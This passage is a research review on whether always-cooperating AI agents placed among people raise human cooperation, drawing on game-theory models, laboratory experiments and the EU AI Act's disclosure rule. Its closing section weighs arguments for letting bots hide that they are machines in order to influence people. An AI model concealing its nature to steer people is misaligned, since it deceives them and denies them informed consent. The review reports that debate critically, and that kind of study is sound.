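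About 70% of players cooperated at first. Cooperation then fell at much the same pace whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed. In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62% of early choices matched the rule "do whatever earned the most in your neighbourhood", and the share that didn't match shrank by about 4% a round.

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule to the players' choices and estimated a selection strength β of 1.20 ± 0.25. They don't state the unit, but it has to be per euro. If it were per ten cents, a player would copy a neighbour who earned €0.40 more 99% of the time, and the players were far less predictable than that.

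Grujić and Lenaerts provide a second estimate from a 50-round experiment with 144 people on the same kind of grid. Cooperating with four neighbours reduced a player's earnings by 4 points a round. When players could see their neighbours' earnings, each point they were behind raised their odds of switching by about 6.6%, compared with 2.7% when they couldn't.

The table puts these estimates on the same scale as the models. The middle column shows how much a player's odds of switching change when the other choice earns more by an amount equal to the full cost of cooperating. The last column uses Cardillo and Masuda's equation for a large well-mixed population.

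| | Odds of switching multiplied by | Share of Samaritan AIs needed for full cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, β = 0.1, c = 0.5 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, earnings hidden | 1.11 | 10% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts, earnings shown | 1.29 | 23% |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 1.62 | 38% |
| Model, β = 1, c = 0.5 | 1.65 | 39% |
| Model, β = 10, c = 0.5 | 148 | 99% |

On this evidence, simulations at β = 10 make people far too sensitive to earnings, and those at β = 0.1 make them not quite sensitive enough. Masuda was therefore broadly right that selection among people is weak. Traulsen and colleagues add that results derived for very weak selection may still not always apply, because selection among people is stronger than that.

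### Switching without copying

The last column is generous to zealots, because it treats every switch as copying. In the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, players often switched when all their neighbours were doing the same as they were, so there was nobody to copy. The fitted curves give these chances of switching:

| Player | Neighbours | Chance of switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator | all cooperate | 28% |
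| Cooperator | best-paid defector earned €0.40 more | 59% |
| Defector | all defect | 25% |
| Defector | best-paid cooperator earned €0.40 less | 23% |

Cooperators who saw a defector doing better switched about twice as often as those who saw no defector, which is consistent with copying. (The 28% is rough because it comes from only 45 cases.) Defectors were about as likely to start cooperating when they saw no cooperator as when they saw one who earned €0.40 less.

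A Samaritan would often give others less reason than that to copy it. If all its neighbours defect, it earns nothing, while a defector beside it earns at least €0.70. At that gap, the curve gives an 18% chance of switching, lower than with no cooperator to copy. Traulsen and colleagues also give a formula that would allow for more copying, because it adds spontaneous switches to these curves. But the formula probably counts those switches twice, since they appear to have fitted the curves to all the switches players made.

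Random switching also weakens the effect of any copying that does occur. Suppose people in a large population choose at random three times in ten, roughly the rate that Traulsen and colleagues' fit implies for the last round, and otherwise copy at the selection strength measured in that study. Adding the random choices to the rate equation gives 37% cooperation without zealots and 42% when zealots make up 9% of the population. If nobody chose at random, the same zealots would raise cooperation from zero to 16%. No number of zealots can produce full cooperation as long as people keep trying defection on their own.

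Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) looked again at the same 400 players in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and cast more doubt on copying. About 75% of choices matched what the best earner nearby had just done. But the best earner was nearly always a defector, so a player who defected for any reason would usually look like an imitator. When the researchers shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times, which made real copying impossible, the matches were only slightly less common.

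The small difference was statistically significant in this experiment, but not in an earlier one on a larger grid, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, where more than 70% of choices matched the best earner's. This weakens the evidence Masuda cites that people fail to copy the best earner about 30% of the time, because many of the matching choices probably weren't copied either.

A different rule described the players better. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours cooperated, whereas players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. If people behave this way, a zealot helps to keep its cooperating neighbours cooperating but makes its defecting neighbours less likely to start. This is nearly the opposite of Masuda's model, in which zealots can convert a population of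 defectors one by one. An operator would therefore do better to add the agents early, while at least half of the people are still cooperating.

Grujić and colleagues also simulated populations that followed each of the rules they had fitted. None of the rules made cooperation more common on a grid than among reshuffled neighbours, even in much larger populations. If that is true of people generally, whether agents protect or break up clusters of cooperators would matter less than the network models suggest, because people wouldn't form those clusters.

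Grujić and Lenaerts found better evidence of imitation. People who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to a better earner's choice than people who couldn't, and the effect grew with the gap in earnings. The better earner was usually a defector, though, so this kind of imitation mostly works against a zealot. In the researchers' regression, showing earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28%, but the regression treats each of some 7,000 choices as independent. Participants' individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

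### Learning from one's own earnings

People may also change their behaviour without paying much attention to anyone else. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) argue that many people are what they call confused learners, who start a public goods game unsure how to make money and gradually learn that contributing loses them money.

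In this game, each unit that a player contributes brings a return of m to everyone in the group, the contributor included. If m is 0.4, contributing a unit costs the player 0.6. That cost is hard to notice, because the player's income also goes up and down with what the others give. Burton-Chellew and West measure how much of the possible variation in income a player controls in a group of N:

influence = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(N − 1))

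An experiment tested the idea with 216 people who didn't know they were in a group. Each could put up to 20 coins a round into a "black box", which returned an amount that depended on what other participants had put in. With three people and m = 0.4, influence was 43%, and contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When influence was only 11% or 12%, because the group or the return was larger, contributions ended just above 50%.

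The same pattern appeared in 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49% of what people could give and fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round. They fell faster where influence was higher, and generally faster where people could see their groupmates' payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West found that several explanations based on fairness or generosity fitted the rates of decline less well. They also looked at ten games where contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. People still began by giving only about 66%, which suggests that many did not understand the game.

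As in the donation game, a zealot does little to encourage cooperation among people who learn this way. It might even speed up the decline, since a partner who gives the same amount every round makes it easier for people to see what their own contributions cost them. In a group of four with m = 0.4, a player's influence is 33%. If one of the other three always contributes, the same calculation gives 43%, the level at which contributions fell fastest in the black box. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

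The best-known rival to this account is conditional cooperation, the idea that people contribute if others do and stop when others disappoint them. In 1988 the economist James Andreoni found that contributions recovered when a game was restarted, which is hard to explain if people had learned not to contribute. But Nax (2015) reports in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* that conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing were made clearer. And in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned the income-maximising choice even when their partners were computer players choosing at random.

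Laboratory games may also exaggerate the role of learning, because they are short and unfamiliar. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. The borrowers took loans as groups, and everyone in a group lost access to further credit unless the group repaid in full. Cooperation also declined there, but Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour, not to borrowers becoming more rational.

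### Planted contributors

*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) shows that a committed contributor has some good influence on other people, which would not happen if people learned only from their own earnings. People recruited online played in networks of 24, where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, a player received 10 points, decided how many to contribute to a pool shared with those neighbours, and then saw what each neighbour had given. The five kinds of network ranged from four separate groups of six to a random network, and the kind used made no significant difference.

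In 30 of the games, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions (17%), and either contributed all 10 points every round or contributed nothing. The researchers spread these positions out so that almost every human player had exactly one of them as a neighbour. The full contributors raised what the other 20 players gave and the non-contributors lowered it, so people responded to bad examples from their neighbours as well as good ones.

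Suri and Watts then ran 20 more games with four full contributors placed in two adjacent pairs. Some people had two full contributors as neighbours, and others had none but were connected to one through somebody else. People with two full contributors as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, whereas the models suggest that two should have more effect than one.

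Suri and Watts interpret this as free riding, in which too much generosity nearby tempts people to hold back. It resembles the crowding out in the snowdrift game, but the payoffs here provide no incentive for it, because a contribution costs the giver the same whatever the neighbours do. The games compared were run at different times, but the researchers checked for drift by running more all-human games, and contributions in those had, if anything, risen slightly.

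Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, reached a more favourable result in four studies of group members who always contributed. These consistent contributors led others to contribute more and cooperate more often, at no apparent cost to themselves. Weber and Murnighan attribute this to what people inferred about their group's norms. If so, a zealot influences people by showing them how members of their group behave, and an agent might lose that influence if people didn't regard it as a member.

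### Does cooperation spread further?

In the models, people whom a zealot converts go on to convert others. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010) provides the most optimistic evidence for such a cascade, and Masuda cites it as a reason for modelling cooperation as contagious. It reanalyses published public goods experiments in which people played in groups of four and joined new groups of strangers each round. People who had been in more generous groups gave more in later rounds, when they were playing with different people. The influence lasted for several rounds and reached three degrees of separation, from a person to someone they met, to someone that person met, and on to one more. Fowler and Christakis estimate that each extra contribution in the first round was tripled over the course of the experiment because other people gave more as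 a result.

Suri and Watts looked for the same effect with planted full contributors and didn't find it. People two steps away from the planted players gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games, even though the people in between gave more.

The two results may be compatible. Influence weakens at each step, so if people passed on a fifth of any increase, only a twenty-fifth would reach the second step, and an effect that small might not be detectable in 20 games. The settings also differ. Someone who moves to a new group each round can keep giving generously and influence people who have never met the committed contributor. In a fixed network, that person faces the same ungenerous neighbours every round, and their influence lowers contributions again. Suri and Watts's design is still more relevant for predicting the effect of a committed contributor, because they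 inserted one and measured what happened around it.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) examined how cooperation and defection spread. Groups averaging 20 people played a game in which cooperators gave up 50 points per neighbour and each neighbour gained 100. Both behaviours were contagious in fixed networks. The paper's regression implies that if one more of a defector's four neighbours cooperated, the defector's odds of switching to cooperation rose by about 22%. This effect is modest and covers only direct neighbours.

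Jordan and colleagues report that only defection was contagious in three earlier experiments on fixed networks. They suspect this was because participants in those experiments saw how much their neighbours earned, and so could see that defectors did better. Their own participants saw only their neighbours' choices. This explanation would agree with the models, in which hiding payoffs weakens selection and makes zealots more effective. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Grujić and Lenaerts found the moody pattern even among people who couldn't see their neighbours' earnings.

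The options people have for punishing defectors also matter. Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, found that cooperation spread from person to person in every version of a laboratory game, but spread further and lasted longer when punishment reduced the punisher's payoff a little and the target's a lot.

### Bots that don't rely on being copied

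Some of the bots that have changed human groups most did so without setting an example for people to copy. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a game in networks of 20. Each player had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had. A group could get stuck when everyone had made the best choice available locally but some neighbours still had the same colour. Some networks included three bots that mostly chose sensibly but occasionally picked a colour at random. When the bots were in central positions and a small proportion of their choices were random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%.

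Copying a bot's colour in this game would have created a clash. The bots helped by disturbing arrangements that had become stuck, which also changed how people played with one another. So a few simple agents can have effects well beyond their own neighbours. But all the players wanted the same outcome, and nobody could gain by letting the others down, so the game provides little evidence about whether bots can overcome a temptation to defect.

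The network-rewiring bots described earlier raised cooperation despite that temptation. Steering people away from defectors gives everyone a selfish reason to cooperate, because a known defector may lose partners. That reason seems to be strong. In the networks where Jordan and colleagues let people change partners most often, cooperation stayed stable instead of declining. Defectors in those networks were fairly likely to start cooperating even if their current neighbours did not, which the researchers attribute to a wish to attract new partners. There is therefore better evidence that agents can raise cooperation by making it easier to leave defectors than by setting an example for people to copy.

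Automated help can also weaken cooperation between people. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and repeatedly had to decide who would give way. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, even after the researchers switched it off. The steering had removed the occasions on which the two people would have learned to take turns, so this effect, too, did not come from copying the machine.

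Much of the research on how committed minorities and conformity affect groups of language-model agents, including Ashery and colleagues' letter game, uses no human participants, so it provides more evidence about machines than about people. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which conformity led a population of individually well-aligned agents into collective misalignment, but they conclude that only direct tests can show whether such dynamics occur in groups that include people. They also discuss a proposal that people carry habits from conversations with AI into their dealings with one another. If that happened on a large scale, an agent could indirectly influence people it never interacted with. The evidence is preliminary, and Yasseri and colleagues point out that such a habit becomes a norm only if people expect the behaviour of one another and reinforce it.

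## Does the effect survive when people know the agents are machines?

Most of the models assume that people respond to a machine's cooperation as they would to a person's. Experiments suggest that they don't, at least when the machine cooperates unconditionally. In the most direct test, students who unknowingly met such agents cooperated about twice as often as usual, but most or all of the increase disappeared among students who knew their partners were bots with nothing to gain. AI agents that talk to people and answer defection with defection have done much better, even when people know they are machines.

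### Hidden zealots, announced zealots and bots

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, recruited 964 students at a university in Kunming, China, to play anonymous prisoner's dilemmas. Players met a new opponent every round, so they could not build a reputation or repay a favour. Whatever the opponent did, defecting earned a player 2 units more than cooperating and left the opponent 4 units worse off, as in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. Each unit was worth 0.5 yuan.

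In the main experiment, 122 students played six blocks of 15 rounds. In two blocks, they played one another. In another two, every opponent was a zealot that always cooperated, but the students didn't know this. In the last two, they read on the screen that their opponent was a player who always cooperated. A separate group of 120 students played a single block after reading that their opponent was a bot that always cooperated and could not receive any money from them. The researchers also repeated the whole experiment with new students and a smaller benefit (b = 3).

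| How often students cooperated | Without zealots | Hidden zealots | Announced zealots | Announced bots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 4, all rounds | 14.3% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 17.3% |
| b = 4, first block only | 21% | 39% | 32% | 17% |
| b = 3, all rounds | 8.4% | 24.2% | 27.2% | 11.0% |
| b = 3, first block only | 13% | 26% | 25% | 11% |

Over all rounds, the zealots roughly doubled cooperation when b was 4 and tripled it when b was 3. Whether students knew that their opponents always cooperated made no significant difference. Cooperation with the bots was significantly lower than with either kind of zealot and not significantly different from cooperation without zealots.

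The students seem to have responded to how their opponents treated them. In the first round of a block, they cooperated no more with hidden zealots (22%) than with one another (27%). By the last round, cooperation had risen to 31% with hidden zealots and fallen to 10% with one another. Students still exploited the zealots in about two thirds of all rounds, including when they knew the opponent would cooperate.

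The gain rarely lasted once the zealots were gone. In the b = 4 sessions, a block without zealots followed a block with them four times. In one case, cooperation averaged 31% with announced zealots, and after they left, the fitted trend fell from 19% to almost zero over 15 rounds. The exception was a group that averaged 29% with hidden zealots and still averaged 24% without them. The models also predict that cooperation in a donation game won't outlast the zealots.

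### Who responded

Shen and colleagues also measured each student's social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's earnings, by asking students to choose between ways of dividing money with someone else. Most of the response to zealots came from students whose choices were prosocial.

| Orientation (b = 4) | Without zealots | Hidden zealots | Announced zealots | Announced bots |
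| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosocial | 19.1% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% |
| Individualistic | 8.4% | 17.1% | 17.0% | 11.9% |

Competitive students showed no significant change, but there were only six of them in the main group. Responding as they did left prosocial students with a lower payoff than individualistic students when the zealots were hidden, with a median of 3.13 units a round compared with 3.93.

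The figures for bots are hard to compare with the others because the questionnaire asked students in the bot group to divide money with a bot that would not receive any of it. Only 37% of them counted as prosocial, compared with 49% in the main group. Shen and colleagues suggest that knowing about the bots made students less prosocial, but people may simply be less generous when nobody receives the money.

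### What the bot message changed

The same problem affects the main result. Students learned from the message about bots both that their opponent was a machine and that it could not benefit from their cooperation. The second fact alone could explain the fall. If the opponent can't receive money, cooperating costs the player 2 units and helps nobody, so even a generous person has no reason to do it.

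A cleaner test would use a bot whose earnings go to a person. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this by using an artificial agent that plays on behalf of a human. This setup is also more realistic, because a company's negotiating or purchasing agent usually earns or saves money for somebody.

The comparison is also weak because the students who met the bots were different people and played 15 rounds instead of 90. Cooperation without zealots generally declined over the long sessions, so the 14.3% baseline is too low for a comparison with beginners. In the table's first-block rows, which correct for this, cooperation with bots is slightly below the level without zealots for both payoffs. The apparent gain of 3 points over all rounds is therefore probably due to the longer sessions. However, the first-block figures without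 bots come from only about 40 students each.

Students cooperated about as often with bots that gained nothing as with fellow students, which fits Burton-Chellew and West's account of confused learners. Much of the ordinary cooperation in this game may have come from misunderstanding or habit. But confusion can't explain why students cooperated more with zealots that could apparently benefit. Shen and colleagues conclude that neither prosocial preferences nor confusion alone explains the results.

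The main treatments also don't test whether cooperation spreads. Every opponent in the zealot blocks was a zealot, so the 31.3% measures how students treated agents that always helped them, not how they treated one another, which is what the models are about.

### When only some opponents are zealots

Shen and colleagues ran further sessions to find out whether a minority of zealots was enough. In these sessions, 480 students met zealots in only some rounds. Each student played one block with hidden zealots and one with announced zealots. In the announced block, the message appeared only when the opponent was a zealot.

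| Chance of meeting a zealot | Cooperation when zealots were hidden | With announced zealots | With other opponents in the announced block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 11.0% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| 35% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 20.7% | 25.2% | 19.1% |

When 25% were zealots, cooperation was significantly below the 14.3% baseline if the zealots were hidden, but above it if they were announced. Hidden zealots raised cooperation significantly above the baseline only when their share was 50% or higher. Shen and colleagues conclude that a minority of zealots can promote cooperation, especially if people know about their commitment.

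The last column casts doubt on whether this result shows a change in norms. At 25%, students cooperated more only with the zealots. They cooperated with other students 13.3% of the time, no more than students who had never met a zealot in that block. Announcing the zealots seems to have let students cooperate with them without changing how they treated anyone else.

Both of the effects at 25% are also less certain than they look. The regression treats every choice as independent, although each student made 15 choices in a block, so it overstates the precision of the results. The baseline again comes from students who played 90 rounds. The fair comparison for students who played only two blocks is with the two sessions where a block without zealots came first or second. Cooperation in those blocks averaged 21% and 14%. Compared with that, hidden zealots in half of all encounters did not increase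 cooperation.

### People exploit machines they trust

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that the penalty is clearest in games that people play once, without communicating. It cites a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty may not be universal, since a later comparison found it in the United States but not in Japan.

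This finding is awkward for anyone deploying Samaritan AIs. If people expect a machine to cooperate and exploit it anyway, making it more reliable only makes exploitation safer, whereas a reliable record would reassure people who held back because they feared betrayal. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that responding to what a partner does and feeling that you owe it something in return are separate parts of cooperation. On this view, people may feel little obligation to a machine even if it always cooperates.

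*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports the same pattern in the experiment described earlier, in which only fair agents matched human partners. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds. They rated agents with a cooperative persona as more trustworthy, likable, cooperative and fair than human partners, but they broke promises to these agents more often than promises to people.

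The experiment also suggests why an agent that always cooperates may fail to set a norm. Participants earned a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in their treatment cooperated, and these guesses predicted their own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. Participants who met fair agents expected a lot of cooperation from others. Those who met agents that always cooperated were divided between expecting others to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. People therefore couldn't infer much from an agent's behaviour about how other people would behave.

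Trust in groups of humans and machines depends on whether people perceive a consensus about cooperative norms, as the title of Makovi and colleagues' paper indicates. Telling people that the agents are machines could weaken the influence on perceived group norms that Weber and Murnighan describe, because a bot's choice isn't evidence of what people do.

### What a label alone does

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of what people were told about their partner from the effect of how the partner behaved. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. About half played with a person and half with a bot, and about half of each group were told the wrong partner type.

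The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished prolonged defection. When people thought it was human, it got more cooperation than humans did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds. When people knew it was a bot, they cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which cancelled the advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether it had just cooperated or defected. This difference persisted over the 50 rounds. The researchers also told another 190 people that players did better if they treated the bot like a human, but they behaved much the same as people who hadn't received this advice.

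The bot's own responses may explain some of the lost cooperation. People defected more when they knew it was a bot, and it reacted to defection by lowering its expectations, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. But people also cooperated less with human partners they wrongly believed to be bots, so the label had an effect of its own. A zealot would keep cooperating when people defected, but that would give them no reason to stop.

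The label seems to matter less in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put each of 236 participants into a group of three people and one bot, and described the bot as either a human or an AI. Each group played ten rounds of a public goods game, where each member could contribute up to 100 tokens a round. Average contributions in the two kinds of group differed by less than half a token, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens.

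In this experiment, some bots always contributed everything, others always contributed nothing, and a third kind matched the group's average. People's contributions did not differ significantly between the three kinds of bot. The bots therefore had no clear influence that disclosure could reduce, so the result isn't evidence that a zealot's influence survives disclosure. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell that anyone was setting an example. In Suri and Watts's experiment, by contrast, people saw what each neighbour gave, and the planted contributors raised contributions.

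Mutzner and colleagues argue that the human majority in their groups may have protected against the machine penalty. They cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues that found a penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. Letting people punish one another raised cooperation in that study, but only a combination of rewards and punishments removed the penalty.

### Agents that talk and retaliate

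Recent language models can avoid the machine penalty under the right conditions. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and told them truthfully what they were playing against. Each participant played seven games. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average.

| Partner and communication | How often participants cooperated |
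| --- | --- |
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before the game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |

Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline significant overall, and in the last three games it was too small to distinguish from zero. So there was no sign of a machine penalty when people could talk to the AI.

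GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, but unlike a zealot, it usually answered defection with defection, and it kept punishing for longer than people did. This gave participants a selfish reason to cooperate. In a game of five rounds, the average length, a participant who always cooperated with such a partner earned 30 points a round, or 150 in total. One who always defected earned 37 points in the first round and, if the partner kept retaliating, 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total. Against a Samaritan AI, the same defector would have earned 185.

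The threat of retaliation alone did not get many of the participants to cooperate. Without chat, the AI opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants always defected. Mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. A single conversation raised it much more. The researchers think the conversation helped people settle on cooperation with a partner that then did what it had proposed.

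Their design leaves some doubt about what effect the chat had. No treatment had two people play without chatting, so we can't tell whether the conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none to remove in this game. The researchers also ran the human pairs and the games without chat at a different university from the other treatments. Before each round, people had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 seconds to chat with one another, to allow for the AI's slower replies.

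When people could chat every round, they tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but to reciprocate whatever another person had done. An agent can evidently get people to cooperate with it without teaching them to treat one another the same way. No one who played against GPT-5.2 then played with a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether their cooperation carried over.

### What disclosure rules require

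The strongest evidence that unconditional cooperators influence people comes from agents that were not disclosed as machines, and the law may prohibit such agents. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the time of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

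For the zealot models, the relevant results are therefore the ones with disclosure. An operator in the EU couldn't count on the 17-point gain that Shen and colleagues found with hidden zealots. But the law requires operators to disclose less than the message in that experiment did. They don't have to say that the agent will always cooperate, or that nobody benefits when people cooperate with it. Shen and colleagues did not test a zealot that people knew only to be an AI, so their experiment doesn't show how much influence would remain after the disclosure that the law requires. The 10-point penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found is a better guide to the effect of the label alone, although their bot wasn't a zealot.

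It is less clear whether the duty covers people who only observe the agent without interacting with it directly, but they could still mistake its cooperation for a person's.

Disclosure is a smaller problem for agents that don't rely on people copying them or feeling obliged to them. The network-rewiring bots of Shirado and Christakis raised cooperation even when people knew about them, and GPT-5.2 achieved high cooperation by talking and retaliating. A Discriminatory AI changes what people earn whether or not they know it is a machine. Disclosure rules therefore favour agents that give people reasons to cooperate over agents that only set an example.

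### Arguments for and against hidden influence

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the main argument for allowing concealment. If people cooperate more when they don't know that a partner is a machine, and earn more as a result, they might reasonably prefer not to know. The researchers compare this with orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to see who is playing because it knows that prejudice could lead it to a worse choice.

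Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also point out that the comparison with blind auditions fails in one respect: blind auditions are fair to the musicians as well as useful to the orchestra, but a machine has no claim to fair treatment. Hiding that an agent is a machine would need to be justified by the benefits to the people deceived, and it may conflict with respect for them and their dignity. They conclude that the people who deal with the machines should decide whether to allow this.

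Consent is hard to get, however, because a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain situations. That would be possible in a company or an online community with clear membership, but it is hard to see how everyone who might meet a bot in public could agree to it.

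The benefits are also doubtful when the hidden agent is a zealot. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people who cooperated more also earned more, because the bot rewarded them for it. In Shen and colleagues' game, each decision to cooperate with a zealot cost the student 2 units. Students still earned more overall with hidden zealots, because the zealots gave unconditionally. But the extra cooperation the zealots inspired went to programs, which don't benefit from money, and it came mostly from the most generous students. It would benefit people only if they also became more cooperative with one another, and the sessions with a minority of zealots showed little sign of that.

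If people discover that bots were concealed, the agents could lose their influence, and trust between people could also suffer. People who learn that some apparently kind strangers are bots may start to suspect any kind stranger, and this could make them less cooperative with each other. The participants who wrongly believed that their human partner was a bot cooperated less.

A general warning that some partners may be machines could be a compromise, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Article 50, because people still wouldn't know when they were dealing with one. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested something similar in a second version of the experiment, where participants knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The key results were the same, so withholding the label did not solve the problem for agents that always cooperated.
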